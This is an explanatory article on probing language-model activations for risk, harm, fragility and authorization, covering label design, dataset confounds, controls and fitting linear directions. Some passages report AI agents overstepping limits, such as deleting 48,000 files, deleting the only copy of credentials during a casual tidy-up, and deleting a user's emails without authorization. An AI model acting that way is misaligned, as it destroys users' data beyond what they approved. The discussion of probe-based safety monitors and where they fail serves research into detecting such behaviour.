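# Probing language models for risk, harm and similar concepts, and telling whether they appear before the decision

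## How a language model carries a concept, and what "before the decision" means

Probing is a method for finding out what information a neural network holds while it runs. A probe is a small classifier that takes the numbers the network has computed at some intermediate point and estimates whether a concept is present, for instance whether the text describes something dangerous. Many recent probes of language models, the networks behind chat assistants and coding tools, target evaluative concepts, such as harmful, risky, fragile or out of scope, that matter for deciding what to do in a situation. Developers want to use these probes as alarms because a probe can give a reading before the model does something harmful. The readings also bear on whether a risk signal inside a model represents something about the situation or only the approval or blocking of an answer.

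Suppose a user tells an agent, a language model that can run commands on a computer, "Delete the folder thesis_data, I need the space." Much earlier in the conversation, an error message showed that the backup drive had failed. The folder is therefore the only copy, but nothing in the request indicates this. Deletions by agents do go wrong in practice. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* describes one case (a junction is a link that makes one folder appear inside another).

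### From the request to the first word of the answer

The software first splits the conversation into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each one. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the next steps in terms that much later work shares. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, 96 of them in GPT-3, and each layer adds two updates to every token's vector. If a token's vector enters a layer as *x*, the layer first adds an attention update, *a*. It then uses a simple neural network called a multilayer perceptron (MLP) to compute a second update, *m*, from *x* + *a*. The vector leaves the layer as *x* + *a* + *m*.

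This running sum is the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues compare it to a communication channel because it does no processing itself. Each layer takes its input from the stream and adds its output back, and whatever a layer adds stays there unless a later layer removes it. The stream's value for one token at one layer is called an activation, or hidden state, and most probes use it as input. An activation has hundreds of numbers in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one.

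Attention moves information between tokens, while the MLP processes each token's vector separately. In models that generate text, each token can receive information only from itself and earlier tokens. The activations over "thesis_data" can therefore reflect the failed drive, because the error message came earlier. If the user had added "it's my only copy" at the end, only the activations from that point on could reflect it.

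After the last layer, the model turns the final token's vector into a score for every possible next token. The software picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again. *Chat templates*, a guide for programmers from the open-model distributor Hugging Face, notes that all such models continue a sequence of tokens, whether or not they have been trained to chat. Training on a huge body of text produces a base model. Given the folder request, a base model might well continue with a second request or a forum reply. Post-training teaches the model to produce an assistant's lines. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) compares this to an author writing a character in a novel.

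The distinction is useful for probing because a concept that a probe finds in the base model cannot have come from refusal training. In *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*, Weng, He and colleagues (2026) compared 18 base models with their post-trained versions and found that post-training did not systematically improve how well probes separated harmful prompts from harmless ones. However, harmful prompts also tend to differ from harmless ones in vocabulary and topic, which base models represent too, so a probe may be detecting those differences instead of harm.

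The software marks who is speaking by wrapping each message in a chat template, a fixed pattern of formatting tokens. It can also add tokens at the end that, as Hugging Face explains, indicate the start of the assistant's answer. Probing studies therefore distinguish the request's last token, here the full stop after "space", from the template's last token, where the model computes the first word of its output. If the model answers directly, that word begins the answer. A reasoning model writes out its working first, so its visible answer may start hundreds of tokens after the end of the prompt.

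### Why a concept might be a direction

Those thousands of numbers may encode the fact that thesis_data has no second copy, but there is little reason to expect one particular number to represent it. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the whole space, together with the weights that interact with it, would leave the model's behavior unchanged, so the individual coordinates have no special status.

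Under the linear representation hypothesis, a model represents concepts as directions in its activation space. An activation can lie more or less far along any direction, and along many at once. In an example from *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), a single activation can score high on "tallness", "pyramid", "peak" and perhaps "Matterhorn". *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) traces the idea to word embeddings, an older technique that gives each word one vector. Sums and differences of these vectors turned out to match relations of meaning. The transformer's design gives some reason to expect the same inside a large model. Every layer takes its input from the residual stream through a linear projection, so a later layer can use a weighted sum to pick out anything that lies along a direction.

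A linear probe is a classifier, separate from the model, that scores an activation for a concept by multiplying each number in the activation by a weight and adding up the products. The weights are learned from labelled examples, such as a few hundred requests that put something irreplaceable at risk and a few hundred that do not.

*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) separates a weak form of the linear representation hypothesis, in which some features lie approximately along directions, from a strong form, in which all or nearly all do. A probe for risk needs only the weak form, as long as risk is one of the features that lie approximately along a direction. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) treats the hypothesis as a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations they count as the same.

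Even then, the direction may not correspond only to the intended concept. Models represent far more concepts than they have dimensions, and the usual explanation, superposition, is that the directions overlap. A probe for "risky" will then also respond slightly to concepts with nearby directions, perhaps "urgent" or "illegal". *Do You CARE to Generalize?* (Karlekar, Shi and colleagues, 2026) notes that a direction learned from one kind of prompt often fails on another, and gives two reasons. The probe may have learned something that merely accompanied the concept in its training examples. Or the model may encode the concept differently in the two settings. For example, blunt harmful requests and those framed as role-play can each separate from harmless requests along a different direction, so a single direction fitted to both kinds matches neither.

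### Three senses of "before"

Studies that find a concept "before" the decision use the word for three different orders.

One meaning of "before" is depth. Layer 10 comes before layer 40 because each layer works on the output of the one below. This order affects what a model can do, as *Hopping Too Late* (2024) found with questions that take two steps, such as naming the mother of a book's author. Lower layers identify the author, and upper layers then look up the mother. If the author is identified too high up, the remaining layers may no longer hold the knowledge needed for the second step. The paper tested this by feeding an activation from a later layer back into an earlier one, and the model often then answered correctly.

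"Before" can also refer to position in the input, where the request's last token comes before the template's last token. Zhao, Huang and colleagues report in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* that activations at the request's last token group by whether the request is harmful, while activations at the template's last token group by whether the model goes on to refuse. Sofroniew and colleagues found a similar split with directions for emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5. They wrote eight prompts in which the user's emotion would differ from that of a fitting reply, and took measurements at the end of the user's message and at the colon after "Assistant", the last token before the reply. The two sets of measurements barely correlated (r = 0.11), and those at the colon predicted the reply's emotional tone better than those at the user's closing punctuation (r = 0.87 against 0.59). Because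 there were only eight prompts, all chosen to make the measurements differ, the results don't show how often they differ in ordinary use.

The last sense of "before" refers to position in the generated text, either before the reasoning or before an action. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict whether a reasoning model would call a tool. Just before the first token of reasoning, the probes reached an AUROC above 0.90 for both main models on both benchmarks. (AUROC is the chance that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5.) *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) reports a similar result for refusal. In Olmo3-7B-Think, the AUROC was 0.949, compared with 0.500 for a control that used only the text of the first generated token.

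Probes can read other choices only late in the reasoning. *Why2Speak* (2026) studied models that may act or abstain. Its probes scored between 0.64 and 0.68 through the first three quarters of the reasoning, barely above the 0.631 achievable from the text alone, then rose to 0.976 at the end. Such a jump does not necessarily mark a decision, because just before a model writes a word, its activations must contain whatever is needed to write that word. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) measured this effect on multiple-choice questions. A probe for the model's answer was at chance sixteen tokens before the model first wrote that answer in its conclusion, and scored 0.857 one token before.

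The three orders can disagree about a single reading. Take as the reference point the last layers on the token just before the delete command, after the agent has written some reasoning, and suppose that a probe for risk responds in one of these places:

| Where the probe responds | Layer | Token position | Generated text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle layers, on the folder's name | earlier | earlier | before the reasoning |
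| Last layers, on the request's last token | no earlier | earlier | before the reasoning |
| Early layers, on the token just before the command | earlier | the same | after the reasoning |

The middle row is easy to misread. Attention at each layer draws on what the layers below it have produced, so something the model works out at layer 50 over the request can reach later tokens only from layer 51 upwards. Something that first appears in the last layer over the request's last token cannot influence the answer, even though it comes earlier in the text. Generated text avoids this limit because each token the model writes is fed back in at the first layer. If the agent writes "this may be the only copy", every layer can use that sentence from then on. The output of a command is also fed in at the first layer, and an agent that lists a folder's contents before deleting it may learn only then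 that there is anything to lose.

Sofroniew and colleagues give an example of a signal that appears late in depth but early in position. In their prompt, a user cheerfully says they have taken Tylenol (paracetamol) and all their pain is gone, then asks for help getting more. Only the dose changes, from 1,000 mg to a life-threatening 8,000 mg. At the digit that differs, the emotion readings show no clear systematic difference in the early layers, but in later layers the reading for "terrified" is higher with the dangerous dose. This difference appears on the user's own tokens, before the model starts its reply. Because the user sounds delighted, the researchers interpret the signal as the model's assessment of the situation rather than a record of the user's mood.

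### Two readings of an early signal

In the folder example, that interpretation is an instance of the perceptual reading. On this reading, a concept found early represents a property of the situation, and the model can use it in whatever it does next. Something in the activations represents "no other copy exists". The model could use that representation when deleting the folder, asking the user to confirm, offering to copy the folder elsewhere first, or answering a question about where the data is stored. It would still represent the folder as irreplaceable if the user had only asked to rename it. "Perceptual" here describes the representation's role and does not imply experience, just as Sofroniew and colleagues decline to infer any feeling from their emotion directions.

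The alternative is an output-stage check, a computation near the answer that allows or blocks a response. In that case, the model may process "thesis_data" much like any other folder name, and risk appears only where the model chooses between going ahead and declining. Such a check could stop every dangerous deletion even if the model had no representation of the folder as irreplaceable that other behaviour could use.

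A model can both represent harm and form a decision to refuse, and Weng and colleagues argue for a pathway of that kind, in which early attention updates expose harmfulness and late MLP updates push towards refusal. An early signal over the user's words is not by itself evidence that the model is representing harm, because it might be a forecast of the coming refusal. Conversely, a probe that predicts a decision might be detecting a fact about the situation. The probes of Esakkiraja and colleagues predict the choice to call a tool, but some of their test prompts offer no suitable tool, and a probe could do well on those by detecting that none is available, even if the model has not yet made a decision.

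The perceptual reading requires information to be available to the model, which is a stronger condition than a researcher being able to decode it, because decodable information may play little part in what the model does. In *Says Block, Still Acts*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave three models scenarios in which a feasible action broke a stated policy. A probe trained on activations from when the models were judging the action still worked when they were choosing what to do, with a best AUROC between 0.756 and 0.875 depending on the model. During the choice, the researchers then added the direction that had pushed the explicit verdict towards "block" to the activations. This moved the models away from the forbidden action only 1.0 to 3.6 percent as far as a direction derived from the choice itself. The scenarios involve written rules about matters such as consent and authorization,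 so the result may not apply to deleting a folder with no backup, which nobody has forbidden.

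## Building examples that isolate the concept

Deleting a folder that has no backup is a different mistake from deleting a folder that a rule protects, and a probe learns to distinguish them only if they have different training labels. If a researcher labels both "risky", nobody can tell afterwards which of the two the probe detects. The first step, before training any classifier, is therefore to replace the vague word with questions that people can answer from the facts of a situation.

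### Turning a vague word into labels

Risk and stakes are easy to confuse. *Framing Risk* (2023), part of the AI guidance from the US standards agency NIST, defines risk as a combination of an event's probability and the size of its consequences. Stakes are mainly about the size of the consequences. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) counts an interaction as high-stakes if the context indicates that the model's actions or outputs could have substantial real-world consequences. Restarting a hospital's records server is high-stakes, but the risk may be low if the restart almost never fails.

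Reversibility describes whether the state before an action can be restored. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sorts the actions of AI agents into five classes. An R0 action changes nothing. After an R1 action, the agent can restore the earlier state exactly. After an R2 action, a known further step leads to an acceptable equivalent with limited effort. Recovery from an R3 action needs a human, an outside process or unlimited effort, and nothing can recall or make up for an R4 action. On this scale, deleting a build cache (files that a program can regenerate) would probably count as R2, and deleting the only copy of a database as R4.

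In their scheme, exact restoration requires that a full record of the earlier state exists, that the agent already has the authority to write it back, and that no outsider has seen or acted on the change. A deleted public post fails the last condition because its readers may remember it. An action's class also depends on the environment. When Waghmare and Sufi closed and reopened a browser tab with unsaved text in a plain text box, the text came back in the versions of Chromium and Firefox they tested but not in Safari. A single label for "close tab" would therefore have been wrong in at least one browser.

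Even careful definitions leave room for disagreement. One of the two authors rated 148 tools, mostly by approving an AI's suggestions, and only 75 of the ratings matched the project's draft labels. Some mismatches came from unstated assumptions about who could carry out a recovery, or whether an outsider might have seen the change. Anyone writing labelling instructions has to settle such points first.

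Fragility has no standard definition in this literature. A working definition combines how easily a thing breaks with how hard it is to restore. Fragility describes the thing itself, before anyone acts on it, whereas reversibility describes an action. Labels should record ease of breaking and difficulty of restoring separately, because a thing can have one without the other. A wine glass breaks easily but is easy to replace, while a bronze statue or a production database behind a deletion lock is hard to break but also hard to restore.

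"Scope" has two unrelated meanings. One is reach, which Owiredu-Ashley (2026) examines in *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* by asking whether an action's effect stays within the user's own objects or extends to another person, an external address or something shared. The other is authorization, meaning whether the user asked for the action. In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) give the example of Emily, who asks an agent to suggest emails she could archive or delete. The agent deletes a handful of promotions itself. The effect stays within her mailbox and she loses nothing of value, but she didn't authorize the deletion. By contrast, an announcement that a user asks an agent to send to a whole company has wide reach but is fully authorized.

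Authorization also differs from ability. An agent may be able to delete a file without having permission to, so Zhang and colleagues deliberately left forbidden actions technically possible in their test environment.

Language models can supply labels cheaply and often agree with one another, but high agreement can hide a shared mistake. Owiredu-Ashley gave three models plain accounts of what an agent had done and asked them to grade severity based on reversibility, reach and whether the action expanded anyone's access. The models' agreement was 0.91, where 1 is perfect, but all three missed every case in which an agent's harmful actions had escalated step by step.

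### Labelling the situation and not the response

The labels also must not be based on the model's behavior. If the positive examples are the prompts that a model refused, the result is a probe for refusal, even if it is called a probe for harm.

XSTest is a widely used set of 450 prompts, each labeled safe or unsafe. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) points out that the label marks what a well-calibrated model should refuse. In such a set, the harmful prompts are also the ones a model should refuse, so a probe that separates the two classes perfectly could be detecting either harm or the need to refuse.

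Labels for behavior are also useful, but they test something different, namely whether a probe predicts the model's responses. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Latent Safety Probes* that a probe's ability to recognize harmful requests is not evidence that it can do this. One of their probes read only the prompt and reached an AUROC of 0.983 against labels of how a Llama model then behaved. It also separated safe from unsafe responses when every request was harmful, which it could not have done just by distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones.

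For agents, the labeller's opinion of the user's plan is the hardest thing to keep out of the labels. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) has good grading instructions for this. If a user asks an agent to delete tests, the grader should treat the deletion as authorized, even if it is unwise. The grader judges how reversible the agent's actions are as a separate item. The same separation works for probe labels. A person reads only the situation, without any model output, and answers each question independently.

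### A worked example: fragility crossed with authorization

In ordinary examples, concepts such as risk and harm tend to change together. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a folder that contains two junk files, two project files and the only copy of a set of production credentials. When a user casually asked for a tidy-up, three of the four agents tested deleted the credentials.

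The scenario works well as a test of behavior but is of little use for training a fragility probe. Unlike the junk, the credentials are irreplaceable, and the user never asked to have them deleted. A probe that separates the two deletions could therefore be detecting fragility, missing authorization, or that the right decision is to leave the file alone.

A crossed design breaks the link by including every combination. Suppose each prompt has a note about a folder, data_07, a request from the user, and an agent's pending command to delete data_07. In half the prompts, the note describes a build cache that a script can recreate in minutes. In the other half, it describes the only copy of a customer database. The user says they have read the note and asks for the deletion of either data_07 or data_08, with the rest of the wording identical.

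| Note about data_07 | User asked to delete data_07 | User asked to delete data_08 |
|---|---|---|
| Build cache, easy to recreate | Not fragile; run the command | Not fragile; hold the command |
| Only copy of a database | Fragile; run the command | Fragile; hold the command |

With equal numbers of examples in the four cells, knowing whether the folder is fragile doesn't help predict the expected decision. This holds only because the user mentions having read the note. Without that remark, a sensible agent would stop and check before deleting the only copy, and fragility would predict the decision again.

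The probe's average scores in the four cells then show what it detects. Write *s*₁₁ for the average when the folder is fragile and the user asked for its deletion, *s*₁₀ when it is fragile and they did not, and *s*₀₁ and *s*₀₀ for the same two cases with the cache. The effect of each factor is:

- fragility: ½[(*s*₁₁ − *s*₀₁) + (*s*₁₀ − *s*₀₀)]
- authorization: ½[(*s*₁₁ − *s*₁₀) + (*s*₀₁ − *s*₀₀)]

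A probe for fragility should have a large fragility effect and an authorization effect near zero. A probe that detects the decision should have a fragility effect near zero and a large authorization effect. A probe might also respond only when the folder is fragile and the user did not ask for the deletion. If it scores 1 in that case and 0 in the others, its fragility effect is ½ and its authorization effect is −½. It may make a good alarm, but it does not isolate fragility.

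A stricter test is to train the probe only on prompts where the user asked for the deletion, then test it on prompts where they did not. The model is expected to make the same decision on every training prompt, so the probe should not be able to learn the decision from them. But many models may refuse to delete the only copy of something, even when clearly told to, and then the decisions would differ. Researchers therefore need to record what the model does and recheck the result on prompts where it made the same choice for the cache and the database.

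Another weakness of the pair in the table is that "database" and "customer" appear only in the fragile prompts, so a probe could succeed by detecting those words. The remedy is to add pairs that reverse the association, such as a database with a tested backup and a build cache that nobody can recreate because the compiler is gone. The phrase "only copy" also gives away the label, so some prompts should convey the fact indirectly, for example through an earlier message about a failed backup drive. All these pairs vary only how hard the thing is to restore, because one command destroys the cache and the database equally easily. Testing the other half of fragility, how easily the thing is destroyed, would take different pairs, perhaps the same database with and without a deletion lock.

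Changing the folder from data_07 to data_08 removes authorization while keeping an explicit request in both versions. If only the authorized prompts contained a sentence of consent, a probe could learn to detect that sentence instead of authorization. Such text can also change how an agent behaves. Qu and colleagues wrote pairs of prompts that were identical except for a block of text setting out what the user consented to. When they removed the block, the rate at which the coding agent Claude Code overstepped rose from 0.0 to 17.1 percent. They conclude that an agent given an explicit statement of scope matches its actions against the text and stops inferring where the limits are. The folder swap tests only stated authorization, so limits that the model must infer need separate examples.

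Real datasets can lack some combinations of the concept and other features. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), people supervised an agent through 18 scripted actions, of which 11 were necessary for the day's goals and 7 went beyond them. Spending, sending and deleting each occurred in both groups, but access to private data occurred only as overreach. That is reasonable in a study of users, but a probe trained on those actions could treat any access to private data as a sign of overreach, and no test on the same actions would reveal the error.

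Zhang and colleagues came closer to a full crossing. They made pairs of tasks in which the user's request has the same limits, but overstepping them causes direct harm in only one of the two. Agents overstepped in 17.9 percent of runs where overstepping would cause harm and 20.8 percent where it would not. A training set in which every overstep is harmful would therefore leave out a large share of real oversteps.

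### When the probe learns the dataset

Most probes for harmfulness have been trained on much cruder data, with harmful prompts from one collection and harmless prompts from another. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) examined what such probes learn. They took harmful prompts from published safety collections such as AdvBench and HarmBench, and harmless ones from collections of everyday instructions and questions such as Alpaca and Dolly. Their main probe reads the last token of the prompt at the last layer. Its accuracy exceeded 98 percent when the test prompts came from the same collections as the training prompts.

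Probes trained on Alpaca and one of two harmful collections missed most of the harmful prompts in collections not used for training. Across seven models with 4 to 72 billion parameters, the probes correctly classified 79.2 to 95.2 percent of Dolly's prompts as harmless, but detected only 0.4 to 43.4 percent of the harmful prompts in AdvBench and 0.0 to 30.5 percent of those in HarmBench. The probe on Gemma 3 27B that detected none of the HarmBench prompts had scored 99.4 percent on the collections it was trained on.

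A probe whose accuracy is near zero may still have learned something about harm. Accuracy depends on a cut-off, and prompts from a new source can all score lower while the harmful ones still tend to rank above the harmless ones. For example, Tsatsos found that a cut-off that caught 90 percent of the unsafe prompts in XSTest caught only 19 to 34 percent of the toxic prompts in another benchmark, OR-Bench, although the same probes still ranked OR-Bench's prompts better than chance.

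Wang and colleagues ran three further experiments that help show what their probes had learned. In the first, they trained a naive Bayes classifier on only the counts of words and short word sequences (n-grams), without using the language model. With single words and pairs, it was between 84 and 100 percent accurate within the collections, mostly above 95. A probe's high score on the same test therefore does not show that it uses anything beyond vocabulary.

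For the second experiment, GPT-4o turned harmful prompts into harmless ones with the same grammar, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes classified only 8 to 37 percent of these rewrites as harmless. When GPT-4o then rephrased the harmless rewrites of AdvBench and HarmBench, accuracy rose to between 82.7 and 100 percent, so the probes' classifications had evidently depended heavily on the form of the request.

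The last experiment used the safe half of XSTest, which contains harmless questions with alarming words, such as how to kill a Python process. The probes wrongly flagged 40 to 80 percent of them.

One might suspect the last layer, where a model is close to choosing its next word. Wang and colleagues repeated the test on AdvBench at the first, middle and last layers of three models, always with the last token:

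| Layer | Accuracy within the training collections | Accuracy on unseen harmful prompts |
|---|---|---|
| First | 94.2–97.9% | 23.3–32.5% |
| Middle | 99.6–99.9% | 31.7–46.0% |
| Last | 99.5–99.6% | 34.2–43.4% |

The middle layer did slightly better than the last layer in two of the three models and worse in the third. Moving the probe to another layer did not fix the problem, nor did using a base model or a different type of classifier. The experiments did not cover other tokens, including those in the harmful words themselves.

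When Wang and colleagues asked the same three models to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones, accuracy was between 96.5 and 100 percent, so the models had access to the information. Wang and colleagues attribute the probes' failure to probing itself. But although they varied the layer, the classifier and the model, they trained every probe on harmful and harmless prompts from different sources. Nothing in that training favors harm over the many easier differences between the two collections.

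Better-matched training data helps. In XSTest, each group of unsafe prompts uses the same alarming words as a group of safe ones. Tsatsos trained probes on seven of its eight groups and tested them on the eighth, repeating this until each group had been held out. On four base models, the probes' AUROC was between 0.878 and 0.931, compared with 0.728 for the best text-only classifier. The advantage shrank on OR-Bench, where the probes scored between 0.669 and 0.840 and the text classifier scored 0.640. The probes also flagged 29 to 42 percent of the harmless prompts that OR-Bench includes because they sound harmful. Matching the words had removed one shortcut, but the probes still responded partly to how dangerous a prompt sounds.

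### High scores on an untrained network

The problem can be easier to see in an untrained model. The developers of Olmo 3 7B, an open model, released checkpoints (saved copies) from throughout its training. An exploratory experiment on 39 of them tracked harmfulness directions for seven kinds of harm, including violence, privacy violations and financial crime. Each direction ran from the average layer 15 activation for harmless prompts to the average for harmful ones. The harmful prompts came from the BeaverTails dataset and the harmless ones from Alpaca.

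Near initialization, when the weights were still essentially random, the directions already had an AUROC of about 0.9. A random network hasn't learned anything about harm, but it gives each token its own random vector, so its activations still carry traces of which words the prompt contains. A linear probe can use those traces much as another classifier would use word counts.

New vocabulary in the test prompts lowered the early scores for some kinds of harm to between 0.6 and 0.8. Scores for violence and privacy stayed near the maximum even at initialization, so some cue remained in the reworded prompts. When the directions had to separate harmful prompts from Wang and colleagues' harmless rewrites, which had the same grammar, the untrained network scored near chance and the scores rose over training. This is what one would expect if the later directions depend on something the model has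 learned.

The early scores were high again with the rephrased versions, because rephrasing had given the harmless prompts a distinct style that even an untrained network could reveal. This also slightly weakens one of Wang and colleagues' results. Their probes may have recovered on rephrased prompts partly because the new wording no longer resembled the harmful collection, so the recovery doesn't necessarily show that the probes had become better at judging content.

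### A control for each failure

Each of these failures has a matching control. In the deletion example, they would look like this:

| Control | What to do | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Word-count baseline | Train a classifier on the text of the prompts alone | It does about as well as the probe |
| Untrained model | Repeat the probing on a network with random weights | The AUROC is well above 0.5 |
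| Shuffled labels | Assign "fragile" at random in training, many times over | The real score lies within the range of the random ones |
| Control task | Divide the kinds of object into two arbitrary groups and train a probe to separate them | It separates them as well as it separates fragile from replaceable |
| Matched length | Give both versions of each note the same length | Length alone predicts the label |
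| Unseen sources | Keep all examples by one writer, or about one kind of object, for testing | The score falls sharply |

The word-count baseline should be the strongest text classifier available. In Tsatsos's tests on XSTest, single words gave an AUROC of 0.679, but sequences of three to five characters gave 0.728, so using single words as the baseline would have made the probe look better by comparison. The baseline should also be tested on the same unseen data as the probe. Li and colleagues did this with probes and a word-based classifier that they had fixed in advance, and the probes did better on prompts from an outside source. Word counts can also help in choosing training examples. McKenzie and colleagues used them to remove examples whose labels could be guessed from words such as "trivial".

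Training on shuffled labels checks whether the procedure produces good scores even when the labels carry no information. In the Olmo experiment, 20 runs with randomly swapped training labels had an average AUROC of 0.512, but at later checkpoints individual runs landed far above or below 0.5. The check therefore needs several runs, because a trained network's activations are so strongly organized that a small accidental imbalance in the labels can line up with a real difference between the prompts.

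Unlike shuffled labels, the labels in a control task follow a real pattern, but not the one of interest. To test whether further training shifts the safety direction in particular, Tsatsos built 38 directions from such labels, in the spirit of the control tasks that John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed in 2019. Of these, 35 came from all the ways of splitting XSTest's eight groups into two sets of four. The other three recorded whether a prompt began with "How", contained a capitalized word after the first, or was longer than the median. Distilling a base model, by training it on a stronger model's written reasoning, rotated the safety direction by 30 to 35 degrees. Most of the unrelated directions rotated by similar amounts, so the shift was not specific to safety. Without the controls, it could easily have been mistaken for a change in how the model represents harm.

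A probe for danger may detect length instead, because dangerous situations often take more words to describe. Tsatsos checked this on XSTest and found that the number of characters in a prompt gives an AUROC of 0.508, about chance, so length cannot explain the probes' success there. Length can also confound comparisons when researchers add text to the prompt. In *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026) appended short instructions after the user's message and read the probe at the end of them, controlling the instructions' length so that they could compare the content. Asking the model to classify the message as malicious or benign improved detection on unseen datasets by up to about 4 points of AUROC (on a scale of 100). Asking it to choose between "A" and "B", with no meaning given to either, helped almost as much. Someone who had tried only the first instruction might have credited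 the whole gain to the idea of malice, when a meaningless choice produces most of it.

Testing on unseen sources is the most demanding control in the table. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) combined 18 datasets of attacks and ordinary text. When every dataset contributed to both training and testing, as is usual, a probe on Llama 3.1 8B had an AUROC of 0.996. When Fomin left out one dataset at a time and tested on it, the AUROC fell to 0.912, and across four models the drop was between 8.0 and 16.5 points. A separate classifier identified which dataset a prompt came from with up to 96.6 percent accuracy. After Fomin merged two closely related datasets, 11 of the resulting 17 were entirely malicious or entirely benign, so recognizing the source was often enough to get the label right.

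Putting both classes into every dataset would remove that shortcut, but probably not the whole gap. Fomin still found a 12.5-point gap between the two ways of testing among datasets that already contained both classes. Reweighting the examples and removing the directions that identify datasets did not close it either.

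## Fitting a linear direction and testing whether the model uses it

A researcher with several hundred requests, matched in wording and labelled as high-stakes or low-stakes, can easily find a direction that separates their activations. Showing that the model relies on that direction takes more work, because the researcher has to change the activations and see how the model responds.

### Recording activations and choosing a layer

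The researcher runs the model on every prompt and saves the activations at each layer for the token positions of interest. The prompts are split into a training set for fitting probes, a validation set for choosing among them, and a test set for measuring the chosen one. If someone tried 80 layers and reported the best score on the same prompts used to pick the layer, that score would overstate how good the probe is, because the best layer scored highest partly by luck.

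Related prompts have to stay on the same side of the train/test split, or the test set will contain near-copies of training examples. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) pairs each question about whether one thing causes another with the reverse question, and keeps each pair together in every split. For the deletion prompts, every version of the note about one folder would stay together.

Fitting a separate probe for each layer and position then shows where the concept is readable. In *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model*, Yeats, Kennedy and colleagues (2026) probed every fifth layer of 18 models to detect faulty tool calls. In most models, the probes had an AUROC above 0.80 at most layers and did best in the middle to late layers. McKenzie and colleagues chose layer 31 of the 80 in Llama 3.3 70B for their stakes probe by cross-validation, which uses each part of the training data in turn for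 validation. Layer 30 did slightly better in a later run.

Because of such near-ties, the exact layer number deserves little weight. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) points out that when probes score perfectly at several layers, the "best" layer depends only on how the software breaks ties. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable while Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (Cao, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) avoids choosing a single layer by reporting the median over most of the layers in a model's upper half.

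### Two ways to fit the direction

The simplest method subtracts one average from another. If *μ*₊ is the average activation for high-stakes prompts and *μ*₋ the average for low-stakes prompts, the direction is

*v* = *μ*₊ − *μ*₋

and an activation *h* gets the score *v* · *h*, the weighted sum of its numbers.

Logistic regression searches for weights *w* and an offset *b* that turn each activation into a probability of being high-stakes:

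*p* = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*w* · *h* + *b*)))

With *y* = 1 for high-stakes prompts and *y* = 0 for low-stakes ones, the fit minimizes

−(1/*n*) Σ [*y* log *p* + (1 − *y*) log(1 − *p*)] + *λ*‖*w*‖²

The sum runs over the *n* training prompts and penalizes confident mistakes. The last term, called regularization, penalizes large weights. An activation has thousands of numbers and the training set may have only a few hundred prompts, so many sets of weights separate the training prompts perfectly, some only because of chance patterns in those prompts. A larger *λ* makes the probe less sensitive to these patterns, and its value can be chosen with the help of the validation set.

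To see how the methods differ, suppose an activation has just two numbers. Four high-risk prompts have activations (3,1), (2,2), (4,1) and (3,2), and four low-risk prompts have (1,1), (0,2), (1,2) and (2,1). The averages are (3, 1.5) and (1, 1.5), so the difference of means is (2, 0), and projecting onto it uses only the first number.

The high-risk prompts score 3, 2, 4 and 3 on that first number, and the low-risk prompts score 1, 0, 1 and 2. There are 16 ways to pair a high-risk prompt with a low-risk one. The high-risk prompt scores higher in 15 pairs and ties in one, which counts as half, so the AUROC is 15.5/16, or about 0.97. The two groups' average scores differ by 2 and the pooled standard deviation is √(2/3), or about 0.816, so d′ is 2/0.816, or about 2.45.

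The second number has the same average in both classes, but within each class it tends to be low when the first number is high, so adding the two cancels some of the spread. The high-risk scores become 4, 4, 5 and 5, and the low-risk scores 2, 2, 3 and 3. The AUROC rises to 1 and d′ to 3.46. A lightly regularized logistic regression finds roughly this direction, (1, 1). As *λ* grows, its direction turns back towards the difference of means.

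Logistic regression is usually the better choice for detection if there are enough examples to fit it. The difference of means suits small datasets because it has nothing to tune. It is also a natural choice for steering, since adding it to an activation moves the activation by the average gap between the classes.

The weakness of a mean difference is that it includes everything that differs on average. *Decomposing and Steering Functional Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2026) compared mean differences for six concepts. One shared component, apparently a sign that someone had modified the prompt, explained 68 to 97 percent of the variance. Trained probes for the same six concepts pointed in nearly unrelated directions, with all cosine similarities between -0.25 and 0.25.

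Before fitting a logistic regression, researchers usually rescale every coordinate to the same spread, so they have to convert the weights back before using them to edit the model. Jiang notes that this conversion gives extra weight to coordinates that barely vary. In one of Jiang's models, the activations varied no more along the converted direction than along a random one, so deleting that direction could not show much about whether the model uses it.

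### When AUROC stops moving

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. If all four high-risk points in the example moved 4 units to the right, the AUROC would be 1 and d′ about 7.35. If they moved only 2 units, the AUROC would still be 1, but d′ would be about 4.90. An alarm threshold set midway between the classes after the 4-unit shift would be much closer to the high-risk scores after the 2-unit shift.

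Cao and colleagues trained probes for harmful requests on eight chat models and applied them to 138 fine-tuned versions. At the template's last token, the AUROC never fell below 0.981. But in the versions where fine-tuning had weakened refusal, d′ fell to a median of 0.38 times its original value, and the original threshold missed a median of 39 percent of harmful requests. The AUROC alone would not have revealed those misses.

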